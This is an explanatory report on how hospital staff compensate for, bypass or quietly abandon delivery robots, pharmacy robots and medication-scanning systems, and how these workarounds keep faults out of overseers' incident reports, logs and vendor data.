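# How Frontline Hospital Workers Work Around Autonomous Systems, and What That Hides from Overseers

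## What a workaround is and how it can hide a fault

A workaround is an informal way for staff to get a task done when a system blocks, delays or fails them. Workarounds are common in hospitals, and more and more of the systems that staff work around act with little human direction, such as robots that carry supplies, cabinets that release drugs and software that scores a patient's risk. When a nurse frees a robot that has jammed in a doorway, the delivery arrives and no patient is worse off. The jam is still a fault, which means any failure of a system to do what it is meant to do, whether or not anyone is harmed. Unless the nurse tells someone, the fault stays hidden from the overseers, who judge the robot from a distance: hospital managers, safety and AI committees, vendors and regulators.

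### The systems

Delivery robots are motorised carts that take linen, meals, medicines and laboratory samples along hospital corridors. They steer using a stored map and sensors, and many can call a lift or open a door over the building's network. Pharmacy robots store and pick drug packages or pack single doses into barcoded bags. An automated dispensing cabinet is a computer-controlled drug cupboard on a ward. A nurse logs in and selects a patient, and the cabinet unlocks the drawer that holds the medicine a doctor has ordered. In an emergency, the nurse can use an override to take a drug without waiting for the order. An override is any recorded decision by staff to set aside a system's alert, block or recommendation.

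In barcode medication administration, the last check before a dose, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug package, and software compares both with the prescription. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice in four Dutch hospitals. The scan is meant to secure five "rights": the right patient, medicine, dose, route and time. In three of the four hospitals, pharmacy technicians fill a labelled tray for each patient, and the nurse wheels the trays and a computer round the ward. Scanning is much less autonomous than a robot, but much of the research on workarounds is about giving medicines.

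Clinical decision tools are software that gives staff alerts, risk scores, readings or drafts about a patient. They may warn that two drugs interact, estimate the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or mark a suspected fracture on an X-ray, and newer ones draft notes and letters. A doctor or nurse still makes the decision, at least officially, so they can easily correct or ignore the tool without telling anyone.

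### What counts as a workaround

Researchers use the word "workaround" in different ways. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that only 17 defined the term. The review defines a workaround as behaviour that may differ from the organisation's prescribed procedure and that gets round or temporarily fixes an "evident or perceived" hindrance, so that the worker can reach a goal or reach it more readily. Because the hindrance may only be perceived, a workaround does not prove that there is a fault. A nurse in a hurry, for example, may work around a scanner just because it seems slow.

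Other definitions also judge the practice. Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021), in *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, call a workaround "a non-compliance and a violation" of an organisation's rules. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems*, a study of how hospitals handle payment rules, describes workarounds as often being improvised repairs of badly designed or impracticable work processes. The same act can fit both descriptions, and choosing between them largely means choosing whom to blame. Defining a workaround by its purpose, getting the task done, leaves open both who is to blame and whether the practice is safe. Leaving safety open seems right, since Debono and colleagues conclude that workarounds can both undermine and support patient safety.

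Workarounds are also hard to count. Van der Veen and colleagues adopt an earlier definition, "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow", but in practice they count deviations from a ward's written protocol. Their examples include a nurse who loses her thread after a disturbance and forgets a patient, which is a slip rather than an attempt to get round something. Protocols also differ between hospitals, so a workaround rate depends on the rules as well as on the staff. For a sleeping patient, one of the four Dutch hospitals had nurses leave the medicine at the bedside, register it as given and check at two in the morning, while two others had them leave it unregistered. In some hospitals, procedure is to hang the wristbands of short-stay surgical patients on the medicine cart, yet an earlier catalogue of 15 types of barcode workaround by Koppel and colleagues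 includes patients' barcodes stuck to computer carts.

### Compensation, bypass and quiet non-use

Workarounds take three forms, and each keeps something different out of sight.

Compensation means correcting a fault before it has an effect. For example, a doctor opens a discharge letter drafted by software, sees that it leaves out a penicillin allergy, adds the allergy and signs. The family doctor receives a correct letter, so anyone who judges the software by the signed letters will miss the omission. They could find it only by comparing the signed letters with the original drafts, if the hospital kept them.

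A bypass skips a safety check that the system imposes. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), an ethnography of nurses in two Australian hospitals, cites a common example in which nurses scan a barcode on a sticker or a sheet of paper instead of the one on the patient's wrist. The software registers a match, but this confirms only that the barcode belongs to the patient on the screen, not that the same patient is in the bed. The bypass hides the fact that the safeguard is unworkable. Perhaps the wristbands smudge, the scanner's cable is too short, or scanning means waking patients at six. The scanning record looks complete and shows none of these problems. An override, by contrast, leaves an entry that someone can later count.

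In quiet non-use, staff stop relying on a system for a task while it remains officially in service. Nurses might carry urgent samples to the laboratory themselves because the robot is late too often, while the robot continues its scheduled rounds. Managers then pay for a system that nobody relies on, and may plan around it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an earlier example from an automated plant, where management had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

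One form of workaround can gradually become another. A nurse who carries one sample by hand because the robot is stuck is compensating. If she carries samples by hand every day and has stopped looking for the robot, that is quiet non-use.

Workarounds differ from sabotage, and Debono and colleagues excluded malicious violations from their review. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), an article on work that goes unseen, the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss retell an example from a study of domestic workers. A maid who was tired of doing the washing left the soap half rinsed out, the clothes turned brown, and her employer found another woman for the job. Her plan worked only because the employer saw the brown clothes. When staff compensate for a fault, however, the good result shows no sign of what went wrong.

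Over-reliance also differs from a workaround in that staff accept a system's output without checking it, so nobody catches the fault before it takes effect. Bainbridge argued that operators stop watching automation effectively after it has run for a long time without trouble. Workarounds and over-reliance can look alike to an overseer, because a tool may attract few complaints whether doctors silently correct its mistakes or let them through. The difference shows only in what happens to patients.

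### The ideas behind the research

Freeing robots and fixing drafts is invisible work, meaning work that a system needs but that appears in no job description, record or budget. Star and Strauss wrote that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished product, and these indicators change with the setting. They cite nurses as workers whom everyone sees but whose work goes unnoticed. Hospitals routinely threw away nursing records after patients went home. In Iowa, a network of more than 300 nurses and nursing researchers began classifying what nurses do, partly to get it into the medical record.

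The article also covers how managers allocate resources using numbers taken from work they have never watched. A robot's tally of completed deliveries is one such number. The article argues that technical help moves work rather than eliminating it, sometimes to the machine and just as often to other people.

Star and Strauss nevertheless refused to recommend more visibility for its own sake. It could subject nurses to closer surveillance and more paperwork, and they wanted to keep some room for judgement. Some workarounds are visible only to the person who devised them, and some work stays hidden for good reasons. Any scheme for exposing hidden faults therefore has to account for staff who would rather not have their own workarounds exposed too.

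Bainbridge's paper, which is about process plants and flight decks, explains why automation creates such work. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable tries to remove him, but leaves him "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for them. He must also monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than he can. A nurse who comes upon a stuck delivery robot lacks the control room and job title that Bainbridge's operators had, and probably has a patient waiting.

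Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. The controller keeps correcting for a variable that has begun to drift, so operators don't notice the trend until it is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". When hospital staff compensate for a system's faults, their corrections hide the trouble from overseers rather than operators. Deliveries arrive and letters are accurate, so the safety committee doesn't see the trend that would have worried it.

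Workers may not always be able to compensate in this way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once done the job by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Workers who compensate for a system's faults rely on the same kind of skill. A doctor who has only ever edited drafts of discharge letters may not notice what a draft lacks, as a doctor who has written hundreds of them would. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up Bainbridge's argument, calls variability "an indispensable asset", without which few of the usual ways of combining people and machines would work. If so, an overseer who knows only the machine's results does not see how workers' adjustments help produce them.

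Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is how rule-writers and designers think staff deliver care, from work as done, which is what staff actually do. The Australian ethnography compared the two. The researchers drew a "gold standard" map of the steps for giving medicines in each hospital, using policy documents, training sessions and advice from the experts who had introduced the software. They then followed nurses on their rounds and asked them about any departures from the map. Over 91 shifts the researchers routinely saw workarounds, yet some nurses denied using or tolerating them. Official documents almost never mention workarounds either, so an overseer who reads the policy and then asks the staff may learn only about work as imagined.

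*I know I shouldn't but …* also describes two attitudes to the gap. Safety-I, the traditional approach, treats a departure from policy as a threat. Safety-II focuses on how people adapt successfully when conditions vary, and treats some departures as necessary for safe care. Hospitals tend towards Safety-I, so a nurse with a useful workaround has good reason to keep quiet about it.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, distinguish two ways workers respond to a problem. First-order problem solving fixes the problem at hand, as when a night nurse who has run out of clean linen takes some from another unit, which may then run short. Second-order problem solving also acts on the cause or tells someone who can. In their example, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a two-year-old to another ward and left the sleeping child on a specialised bed that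 had to go back. A nurse on the receiving ward dealt with the bed, then rang the intensive-care manager so that it would not happen again. She began the call by saying, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble." Such calls were rare in the study.

### The path of a fault

A fault goes through up to five steps before an overseer hears of it. Suppose a robot is carrying blood samples to the laboratory.

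1. The fault occurs. Someone has parked a bed beside the lift, the robot fails to find a way round it, and it stops.
2. Someone notices. A porter comes by after ten minutes. With a decision tool this step may never happen, because a warning that fails to appear looks exactly like a patient who needs none.
3. Someone attributes it to the system. The porter may blame the bed instead, or whoever left it there. Bainbridge remarked that people may disagree about where an error came from, and that they may report some types more readily than others.
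4. Someone compensates. The porter moves the bed and the robot goes on. The log now holds an assisted completion, a task logged as completed by the system that needed human help on the way.
5. Someone reports it. The porter would have to find a computer, open the incident form and decide which heading a parked bed belongs under.

An overseer can lose sight of the fault at any of these points, but compensation makes the loss hard to reverse. Without the porter, the fault would probably lead to a missing result and an irritated phone call from a doctor. Once he frees the robot, the outcome is normal, and the only traces are a pause in a log and whatever he chooses to report. He may not think of the robot as faulty, and then he has nothing to report. A report can also mislead. If it reads "bed blocking lift", the hospital may remind staff about beds and never look at how the robot plans its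 route.

Some faults are easier to notice than others. Tucker and Edmondson distinguish problems, which interrupt a worker's task and are known to the worker, from errors, which by definition go unnoticed by the person making them. A stuck robot is a problem, but a wrong figure in a fluent draft doesn't interrupt anyone, so a doctor has to check for it.

Bypass and quiet non-use hide a fault at an earlier stage, by preventing the events that would prompt a report. A nurse who scans a sticker every morning instead of the unreadable wristband no longer has a new failed scan to report. If a ward has stopped giving urgent samples to the robot, the robot cannot deliver them late, and its punctuality figures may even improve.

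Overseers depend mainly on four channels for news of faults.

| Channel | How a fault gets into it | What can happen when staff work around the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A member of staff fills in a form, usually after harm or a near miss (an error or fault caught before it reached or harmed a patient) | The event seems too small to report, or the report names another cause |
| System logs | The machine records stops, scans, alerts and overrides | A rescued delivery counts as completed, and a scanned sticker counts as a scanned patient |
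| Vendor data | The hospital calls for service, or the machine sends performance data to its maker | Staff solve the problem themselves and nobody calls |
| Regulators' databases | A manufacturer or hospital reports a death, a serious injury or a malfunction | No harm follows, and the manufacturer may never learn of the malfunction |

These four channels are not independent. Regulators learn mostly from manufacturers and hospitals, and manufacturers learn much of what they know from service calls, so clean records in all four are not four separate pieces of evidence that a system works. Logs come closest to an independent source because they don't depend on ward staff deciding to write them. But they contain only what their designers chose to record, which may not include a porter moving the bed.

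## Fieldwork with hospital delivery robots

A delivery robot's log may show that it stood still for four minutes and then drove on, but someone has to be in the corridor to see who moved the bed that was blocking it. In fieldwork, a researcher spends days or weeks at a site, watching people work, walking with them and asking about what they have just done. A few such studies, in Denmark and the United States, provide most of the detail about how staff rescue, avoid and look after delivery robots.

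### The same robot on different wards

The founding study is Mutlu and Forlizzi's *Robots in organizations* (2008), an ethnography of a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on post-partum units, which care for women who have just given birth, fitted the robot into their routine, while staff on medical units resisted it. The medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot made more work than it saved, and traffic and clutter in their corridors repeatedly stopped it.

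The robot was a TUG, a box on wheels made by Aethon. According to a blog post about the research, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a post-natal worker called it "my buddy", while people on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying.

The robot did best on the post-natal unit partly because someone there had time to help it. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, Boinot notes that emergencies were rarer on this unit and staff had fewer things to do at once. The unit also had a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients and was always there to load the linen. A hospital that tested a robot on such a ward, and judged it by how smoothly the linen moved, would partly be measuring the ward's spare labour. The robot might then do worse on a medical ward than the trial had suggested.

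In this case the maker, Aethon, did hear about the trouble. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported that the company was using the findings to improve its design.

### A hospital basement in Denmark

The most detailed account of what staff do for robots comes from a medium-sized hospital in Sønderborg, in southern Denmark. In 2016 it installed two robots that hook onto carts and tow them through the basement, so that kitchen staff wouldn't have to haul heavy loads of cutlery and dishes. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports on fieldwork there in May 2020, which consisted of interviews with 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, observation of both robots, and guided tours in which kitchen workers explained their routines. Kristina Tornbjerg's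 doctoral thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), adds a good deal to the published paper. She followed the robots from early morning until they finished in the late afternoon.

The basement was hard for the robots to navigate. Patients, cyclists, clinicians and porters on trucks used its narrow corridors, which had one lane for people on foot or bicycles and another for heavy traffic. Nobody had formally assigned the robots to either lane. The hospital and the robots' developer marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots left them whenever they had to steer round a person or a box. If anything came too close, their sensors made them stop. A robot that could not get past an obstacle waited for it to disappear, sometimes until its battery ran down.

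The designers intended the robots to stop for pedestrians, so in that narrow sense nothing had gone wrong. But the hospital had bought the robots to move carts, and kitchen staff would call it a fault when a cart sits in a corridor all afternoon. Whether an overseer counts such a stop as a fault depends on whether they are judging the sensor or the delivery.

The kitchen's deputy manager described a robot's trip in seven steps: someone sends it off, it drives down the corridor, hooks up a cart, brings it back and so on. Tornbjerg Eriksen counted 28 steps. On the trip she mapped, the robot stopped when a porter drove too close. It stopped again when a health professional pulled out in front of it, and its lights flashed while a recorded voice repeated "Please step back". The robot took five minutes to recalibrate in the middle of the corridor, and a kitchen worker with a cart of patients'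 hot meals could not get past. It then turned so widely to hook up its cart that it blocked the corridor again, and another porter had to follow slowly behind it.

Some of those 28 steps were chance encounters, so the number does not describe an average trip, but it does show how much a manager's picture of the job left out. More surprisingly, only two of the 16 kitchen staff in Sønderborg knew about even some of these steps, because much of the trouble happened while the robot was out of their sight. A manager could have asked most of the kitchen and still not found out. Safety researchers usually assume that the people who do the work know how it is really done, and that the difficulty is getting them to say so.

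#### Looking after the robots

When a robot stopped, the kitchen staff first had to notice. A tablet in the room they called the Robot Garage showed each robot's position on a map, but not its condition or what it was doing. Beyond a certain range, a robot disappeared from the map, and someone had to search the corridors for it.

If the robot had broken down, whoever found it could drive it back with a joystick on its casing. If the joystick failed, they could log in to the robot's own Wi-Fi network with a smartphone, open the developer's website, find the robot's map and list of missions, and steer it with an on-screen joystick. This was so awkward that staff tended to phone the supplier instead. One worker said that when the supplier didn't answer, they left the robots until the next day.

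Other help was more routine. Staff placed carts in exact positions so that the robots could pick them up, and some walked beside a robot for the whole trip to make sure it arrived. The kitchen staff had become "caretakers for the robots", as Tornbjerg and Kanstrup put it. The hospital had not assigned anyone to deal with the robots' errors, so everybody in the kitchen was a little responsible, mostly without training.

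All this compensation was also invisible work. The managers who had bought the robots expected them to save time on errands, but had no figure for the time staff spent on the robots. Managers had a much better idea of what the robots could not be trusted with than of the work it took to keep them carrying dirty dishes. The kitchen manager said that management had kept the robots away from critical tasks such as carrying blood because it did not consider them reliable enough.

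#### Leaving them to charge

Eight of the 16 kitchen staff had taken back some of the robots' work because they did not trust the machines to get it done. "If I want something to be done, I will need to do it myself," one told the researcher. Older workers, who tended to have the morning shift, used the robots more because the carts were heavy. A younger colleague said many young workers skipped the robots because waiting for one could mean the clean dishes weren't ready in time. Another worker said the kitchen really needed the robots again that evening, but staff "just let them charge" because they could fetch the carts faster themselves.

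Four years after the hospital installed the robots, half the kitchen workers were quietly bypassing them and fetching carts themselves. That is a large share, but the figure counts people, not trips, so someone who fetched one cart a week would count the same as someone who had stopped using the robots entirely. This non-use cost the hospital money and returned to the workers some of the heavy pulling that the robots were meant to relieve.

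#### The porters

The robots didn't help the porters and slowed them down, because the porters drove fast trucks in corridors where they often couldn't overtake a slow robot. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them, and others left objects where the robots were due to drop their carts. A kitchen worker thought the porters saw the robots as a threat to their jobs, since the porters had once moved the food trolleys themselves.

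Sabotage, though not a workaround, made faults harder to trace here. A kitchen worker who found a robot stopped in a corridor could not be sure whether it had failed or someone had interfered with it. A supplier could reasonably blame the porters, who could reasonably reply that the robot was always getting stuck. Management had named the robots Prop and Berta, after a man and a cow in a Danish children's story, and the kitchen manager responded by telling porters who swore at them to speak nicely to Berta, who "can actually get upset." This may have helped relations in the basement, but it did not address the width of the corridors, a problem that Tornbjerg and Kanstrup point out the hospital could have discovered beforehand by running a trial.

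### Robots that were only waiting

At Aabenraa, a second hospital under the same management, staff did report stopped robots, but the reports were often wrong. Eight robots ran between the basement, the kitchen and the wards. The software allowed only one robot at a time into certain zones, so robots queued outside them. Staff who saw a motionless robot assumed it had broken down and rang the technician, who looked after the robots alongside his other duties. "Many times, I don't even need to do anything," he told Tornbjerg Eriksen. The queue cleared after about ten minutes, and he thought people should leave the robots alone.

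The kitchen staff's view was also reasonable. Robots that queued all day with dirty dishes delivered them late, and the one person on the evening shift could be left with a whole day's washing-up. Some staff moved the carts themselves to keep to their schedule. Because the software was working as programmed, a technician who judges by the software will think the staff are impatient, while the kitchen staff will think the robot doesn't work.

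The robots also took control of empty lifts, and people then had to wait for the robots to finish with them. Porters who were tired of waiting pressed the robots' emergency stop buttons to keep the lifts free. To kitchen staff, this workaround looked like another robot standing still for no visible reason. A hospital that counted only calls to the technician would have mixed together queues, switched-off robots and real breakdowns. A technician who has answered many false alarms may also be slow to believe a real one.

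The evidence from Aabenraa is thinner than that from Sønderborg. The fieldwork took place during the summer holiday, while builders were at work in the hospital and most of the robots were parked in their docks, so the account rests mainly on 15 interviews.

### A hospital with someone in charge

At Odense University Hospital, two robots carried blood samples to the laboratory, and staff were largely pleased with them. Eriksen and Bodenhagen (2023), in *Understanding human-robot teamwork in the wild*, compared the hospital with the earlier Danish case and gave two reasons for the difference. First, Odense had clearly assigned responsibility for the robots, with simple tasks and immediate troubleshooting. Second, its building suited the robots.

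The thesis describes what this responsibility involved for the hospital's technical manager. He had built the robots himself, fitting sample cabinets onto commercial bases with parts he had in his office, and he trained the staff who used them. He watched the robots' progress on a desk screen, a tablet and a phone. His rule was to start troubleshooting within five minutes of detecting an error, because he thought irritated staff would stop using the robots. He said he could deal with the problem from his phone in 95% of cases, and he had done so from Italy.

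At Odense, the laboratory staff who depended on the robots had no duty to fix them. If a robot got stuck in the lift, they rang one man who had the tools to help and could change how the robots drove. Ringing him took busy staff much less effort than filling in an incident form, and he heard about the problem directly. The robots still needed plenty of help, but most of it now came from him rather than from whoever happened to be passing, so he could see how much they needed.

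#### What he did not hear about

Even so, the technical manager missed a recurring problem. He knew that the robots could not detect objects below a certain height, but not that this was causing any trouble. While following the smaller robot, Tornbjerg Eriksen watched it drive into a hand sanitiser stand and push it along. A woman who delivered the hospital's mail then said that the robot had several times knocked over her parked scooter and scattered the letters across the floor.

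The mail worker had gone to the children's hospital, where the robot began its runs, and asked the people there to get "that thing" under control, but nothing changed. When the researcher told the technical manager, he immediately reprogrammed the robot's permitted zones. A couple of hours later, the researcher met a laboratory worker who was moving a handcart out of the robot's path because he had just been told to.

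The laboratory staff knew whom to ring because they used the robots. The mail worker only shared a corridor with one, and her complaint went to the wrong place. The technical manager's screens might not have helped either, since a robot can knock over a scooter and still deliver its samples on time. A named person with good monitoring can catch the stops that delay a delivery, but he still needs a way to hear from people who have no reason to know his name.

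Staff at Odense may also have helped the robots in other ways that went unrecorded. As a laboratory worker thanked the larger robot for its samples, a cleaner remarked, half joking, that they had to "keep an eye on him all the time and help him." The study does not report how often people like her moved a trolley or held back a bed.

#### How far the comparison goes

A technical manager would surely have helped at Sønderborg, but the two hospitals differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much. The Odense robots carried small loads along wide corridors, while the Sønderborg robots towed carts through narrow ones. The laboratory staff at Odense had never had to carry samples. Porters had done it, and they had plenty of other work and seemed content to give it up.

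The technical manager himself doubted that good support could make a robot work in the wrong place. Odense also has a busy basement, where he had tested robots. "It just doesn't work," he said, because the corridors were too narrow and the trucks too fast. A short visit also could not show how the robots would fare without the man who built them and took calls about them on holiday.

### Moxi in Washington State

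Nurses at MultiCare, an American system of 13 hospitals, went further than the Danish kitchen workers and more or less abandoned their robot, Moxi. Made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, Moxi is five feet tall and has one arm and LED eyes. MultiCare at one point had 14 of the robots in five of its hospitals. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* (2026) is journalism based on what people remembered, not on direct observation of the robots, but the nurses' accounts closely resemble the Danish ones.

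The delivery robot Moxi arrived at Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup in summer 2023 to carry blood samples, supplies and medicines. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse, said that it often got lost, could not work the lift buttons and went back and forth in front of the lift doors. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. Eventually, a human handler had to go with it. Lapkin wondered what the robot was for "if we have a human with her all the time". At Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, the robot followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner, and she had to ride to the robot's floor before she could get out.

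Lapkin and her colleagues did not give Moxi blood samples to deliver. A sample that reaches the laboratory too late is useless, and the nurse must draw another from a patient who may be critically ill. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that a lack of incident reports about spoiled samples would not have been evidence that Moxi could deliver blood safely.

The nurses already had a pneumatic tube system for sending things between floors. One nurse at Good Samaritan said they used Moxi to send sweets to other floors more than for anything else, and a delivery of sweets may well count as a completed task.

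Good Samaritan gave up the robot in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025. "Utilization of the robots was not extensive," management at Tacoma General wrote to staff. Quiet non-use did eventually show up as low utilization, but management could not tell from that whether nurses had no need of the robot, disliked it, or had tried it and found that it got lost. Those explanations call for different remedies, and only the nurses could have said which was right.

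#### The maker's side

Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, told Proof News that MultiCare was an important early partner that helped the company "refine elevator integration" and solve other deployment problems. She said Diligent kept engineers on site for an extended period to learn quickly from real hospital conditions. She also said the tubes met a different need, since they carry small, urgent items between fixed points, while Moxi can take bulkier loads to several stops. MultiCare said it had learned a great deal, including what worked well.

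Everyone in this dispute has an interest, including the nurses. *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* (Nodell, 2026), a mock obituary in the newsletter of the Washington State Nurses Association, says that the robots needed an escort between floors and never saved meaningful time. The association is a union, and the obituary also asks for investment in staffing. Nurses at Good Samaritan had reason to dislike the robot before they saw how well it worked. One said that it had arrived during contract negotiations, when nurses wanted the hospital to hire extra staff to cover their breaks.

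The trouble with lifts, though, is the best-supported part of the story because all three sources mention it. The nurses complained about the lifts, the union wrote about escorts between floors, and the maker says MultiCare helped it improve the robot's use of lifts. This also suggests that the maker, with its engineers in the building, may have known more about the robot's faults than some of the managers who were paying for it.

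It is much harder to say how typical MultiCare was. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five confirmed they were still using it, and the others did not reply. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering researcher at Binghamton University, found 19 Reddit users who described direct experience of Moxi, all of it negative, but people seldom post on Reddit about deliveries that go well.

### Favourable reports from Texas

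Three Texas hospitals had tried an earlier Moxi with much better results. Tietze and McBride (2020) visited each pilot for six to eight hours and interviewed nurses, care assistants and managers for *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, a report for the American Nurses Association. Staff liked having water and intravenous supplies reliably to hand. Nurses said they used the time they gained to teach patients and prepare them to go home, and some missed the robot when it left. The Dallas hospital estimated that Moxi saved each nurse about five minutes per patient. In Houston, by Diligent's own account, Moxi completed more than 1,150 tasks in a month and may have saved staff about three and a half hours a day.

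These findings deserve some weight because they come from people who worked with the robot and whose accounts were often specific. The report also records complaints. The day shift in one hospital was so hectic that the robot lacked room to manoeuvre, and staff had to wait until eleven in the morning for anything to happen. Linen deliveries saved money at one site but cost money at another, where the robot put clean linen into rooms that didn't use it.

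The study's design favoured positive findings, however. The nurses' association ran it with Diligent, in hospitals that had chosen to take part, had a reputation for innovation and were close to the company's office. The most common theme in staff comments was a positive effect on performance, at 21.2%, but that is a share of the 33 categories into which the researchers sorted the comments, not of the staff or their 119 comments. The report also places "failure management" outside its scope, so it does not examine what staff did when the robot failed.

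The report shows how much human work went into a smooth delivery in Dallas. Charge nurses, who run a ward during a shift, designed two forms listing each patient's procedures and the supplies needed. They filled these in every shift and gave them to Diligent's engineers, who then programmed the robot. Tietze and McBride present this as a good example of how nurses' roles evolve with robotics. In the Danish basement, a similar dependence on staff looked like an extra burden. The Dallas nurses may have found the forms quick and worthwhile, but the report gives the time the robot saved and not the time the forms took.

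The Texas and Washington accounts can both be true. The Texas trial was an easy test because it lasted a month and centred on one nursing unit, with engineers to program the robot and staff who were proud to have been selected. MultiCare used the robots for longer, in five hospitals, and its nurses wanted them to travel between floors. It also had engineers on site, so support alone does not explain the difference. MultiCare's withdrawal does not prove that long deployments fail. At ChristianaCare, a health system that began a three-year pilot in 2022, Moxi made nearly 10,000 deliveries in eight months and saved staff nearly 5,000 hours, according to the American Nurses Association's *Nurse Innovator Spotlight Kat Collard*.

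### The people behind an autonomous robot

A visitor to the Dallas ward who saw Moxi bring the right dressing kit to the right room would have had no reason to think of the charge nurse's form or the engineer who had turned it into a program. Robotics researchers sometimes create the impression that a robot works alone on purpose. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person controls a robot that the people around it believe is autonomous, so that researchers can see how people respond before anyone has written the software. This is acceptable as long as the researchers explain it when they publish.

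*Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes a series of "seemingly autonomous" robots for emergency departments, built by converting a standard crash cart, the trolley that holds emergency equipment. The researchers used the carts with clinical teams, assessed workload and usability, and classified the failures. Researchers in a project like this record failures as part of their results. A hospital that has bought a finished product has less reason to record them. Its staff have other work, and its supplier is not obliged to publish what the engineers on site have seen.

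Staff can at least see a handler escorting a robot through the corridor, and at Good Samaritan the escort became a running joke. Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of California San Diego, told Proof News that workers inevitably end up babysitting the machine, such as by charging its batteries or helping it when it gets stuck.

Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots in nursing are currently best suited to auxiliary and background roles. This is sound advice for patient safety, because a late load of linen seldom hurts anyone. But background jobs are also where others are least likely to notice a worker rescuing a robot.

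### How often, and how typical

Fieldwork is useful for showing how one event leads to another. Tornbjerg Eriksen could watch a porter come too close, the robot stop and a queue form behind it, and then hear a kitchen worker explain why she no longer bothered with the robots. No log or survey in Sønderborg would have connected those events. Fieldwork also reveals work that people don't think to mention, such as moving a cart slightly so a robot can reach it.

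The fieldwork provides much weaker evidence on numbers and on whether the hospitals it describes are like others. The Danish interviewees were people the researcher could reach, some of them through other interviewees, and she acknowledges in the thesis that she may have ended up with those who were cooperative or had anger to express. She analysed the thesis material by herself and did not go back to the staff to check her conclusions. Her review of newer research on hospital staff and mobile robots found just 17 eligible articles, including her own paper on the Sønderborg basement. Caretaking is unlikely to be a local oddity, since it turns up in both Denmark and Washington, but hospitals where the robots cause no trouble may attract less interest from researchers and reporters.

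The researcher's presence also slightly affected what she observed. Porters in Sønderborg asked whether she was controlling the robots, and one wanted her to make them smarter. They may have told her some things in the belief that they were complaining to management. At Odense, she passed on what the mail worker had said, and the robot's route was changed as a result. This helped the hospital, but nobody knows how long the fault would have lasted if she hadn't stepped in.

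The Danish studies don't report how many trips needed human help. A manager who read them would know what to look for in a basement, but not whether a robot there was likely to need freeing once a week or on every run.

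## Observation of pharmacy robots, drug cabinets and barcode scanning

Staff use dispensing robots, drug cabinets and barcode scanners in fixed places or at set times of day, so a researcher in the right spot can record most of what happens. Failures of delivery robots are harder to count because they can happen anywhere in a hospital. One Dutch team counted workarounds by direct observation and checked whether they were associated with medication errors.

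### Two pharmacies and their robots

Dispensing robots changed who did the awkward jobs in two British hospital pharmacies. For *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (2011), Barrett and colleagues spent 20 days observing the pharmacies, which belonged to the same organisation, and carried out 41 interviews. Each pharmacy dispensed 300 to 350 prescriptions a day. The robot was a closed store with room for about 10,000 items. A single mechanical arm inside found boxes by their barcodes and sent them down chutes to the front of the pharmacy. The chief pharmacist had argued for buying robots mainly to reduce errors and speed up the work.

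Three groups used the robot. Pharmacists checked prescriptions. Technicians, who had at least two years of training, mostly picked and labelled the medicines. Assistants, who needed no prior training, stocked the pharmacy and supplied the wards.

Boxes got stuck on the robot's conveyor belts and its arm jammed. While the robot was stopped, nobody could easily get at the medicines inside. The technicians kept ladders ready so they could free boxes and reset the arm. They took courses in maintaining the robot and cleared its system errors every morning. If they couldn't fix a problem, they and the pharmacists agreed on a workaround to use until the vendor's engineers came.

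This was much like the Danish kitchen workers' caretaking of their robots, but the technicians gained from it. Staff used to call picking medicines "shopping", and one technician said it had been like working in a supermarket. Looking after a robot felt more professional, and it helped the technicians' campaign for formal registration as health professionals. A pharmacist said the chief technician knew so much about the robot that the pharmacy would be stuck without her. Her colleagues could see what she did for them because they were waiting at the front for their medicines.

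#### The assistants

The robot mostly made the job worse for the assistants, who loaded it. Pharmacists and technicians had helped decide how the software ranked requests. The arm first picked medicines for waiting patients, then picked orders for the wards, and put away new stock last. Loading dragged on all day, and boxes piled up on trolleys and on the floor. One assistant had to start at seven instead of nine, and others sometimes missed breaks or stayed late. When large ward orders delayed the front of the pharmacy, a pharmacist and the chief technician capped requests at nine of any one item. The assistants then had to pick bigger orders from the shelves by hand.

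They also lacked the passwords needed to clear even a simple jam. When the arm froze, an assistant at the back would walk to the front to find a technician, who had not noticed anything wrong. The researchers watched a technician come over, move a box slightly and leave. The assistant said she had already called for help five times that day. "It is like we are not good enough," she said.

The password rule at least ensured that someone who could change the robot's settings heard about every such jam. An assistant with a password would probably have cleared it in five seconds and told nobody. But hearing about a jam is only useful if someone looks for the cause, and the technician who moved the box went back to work without doing so.

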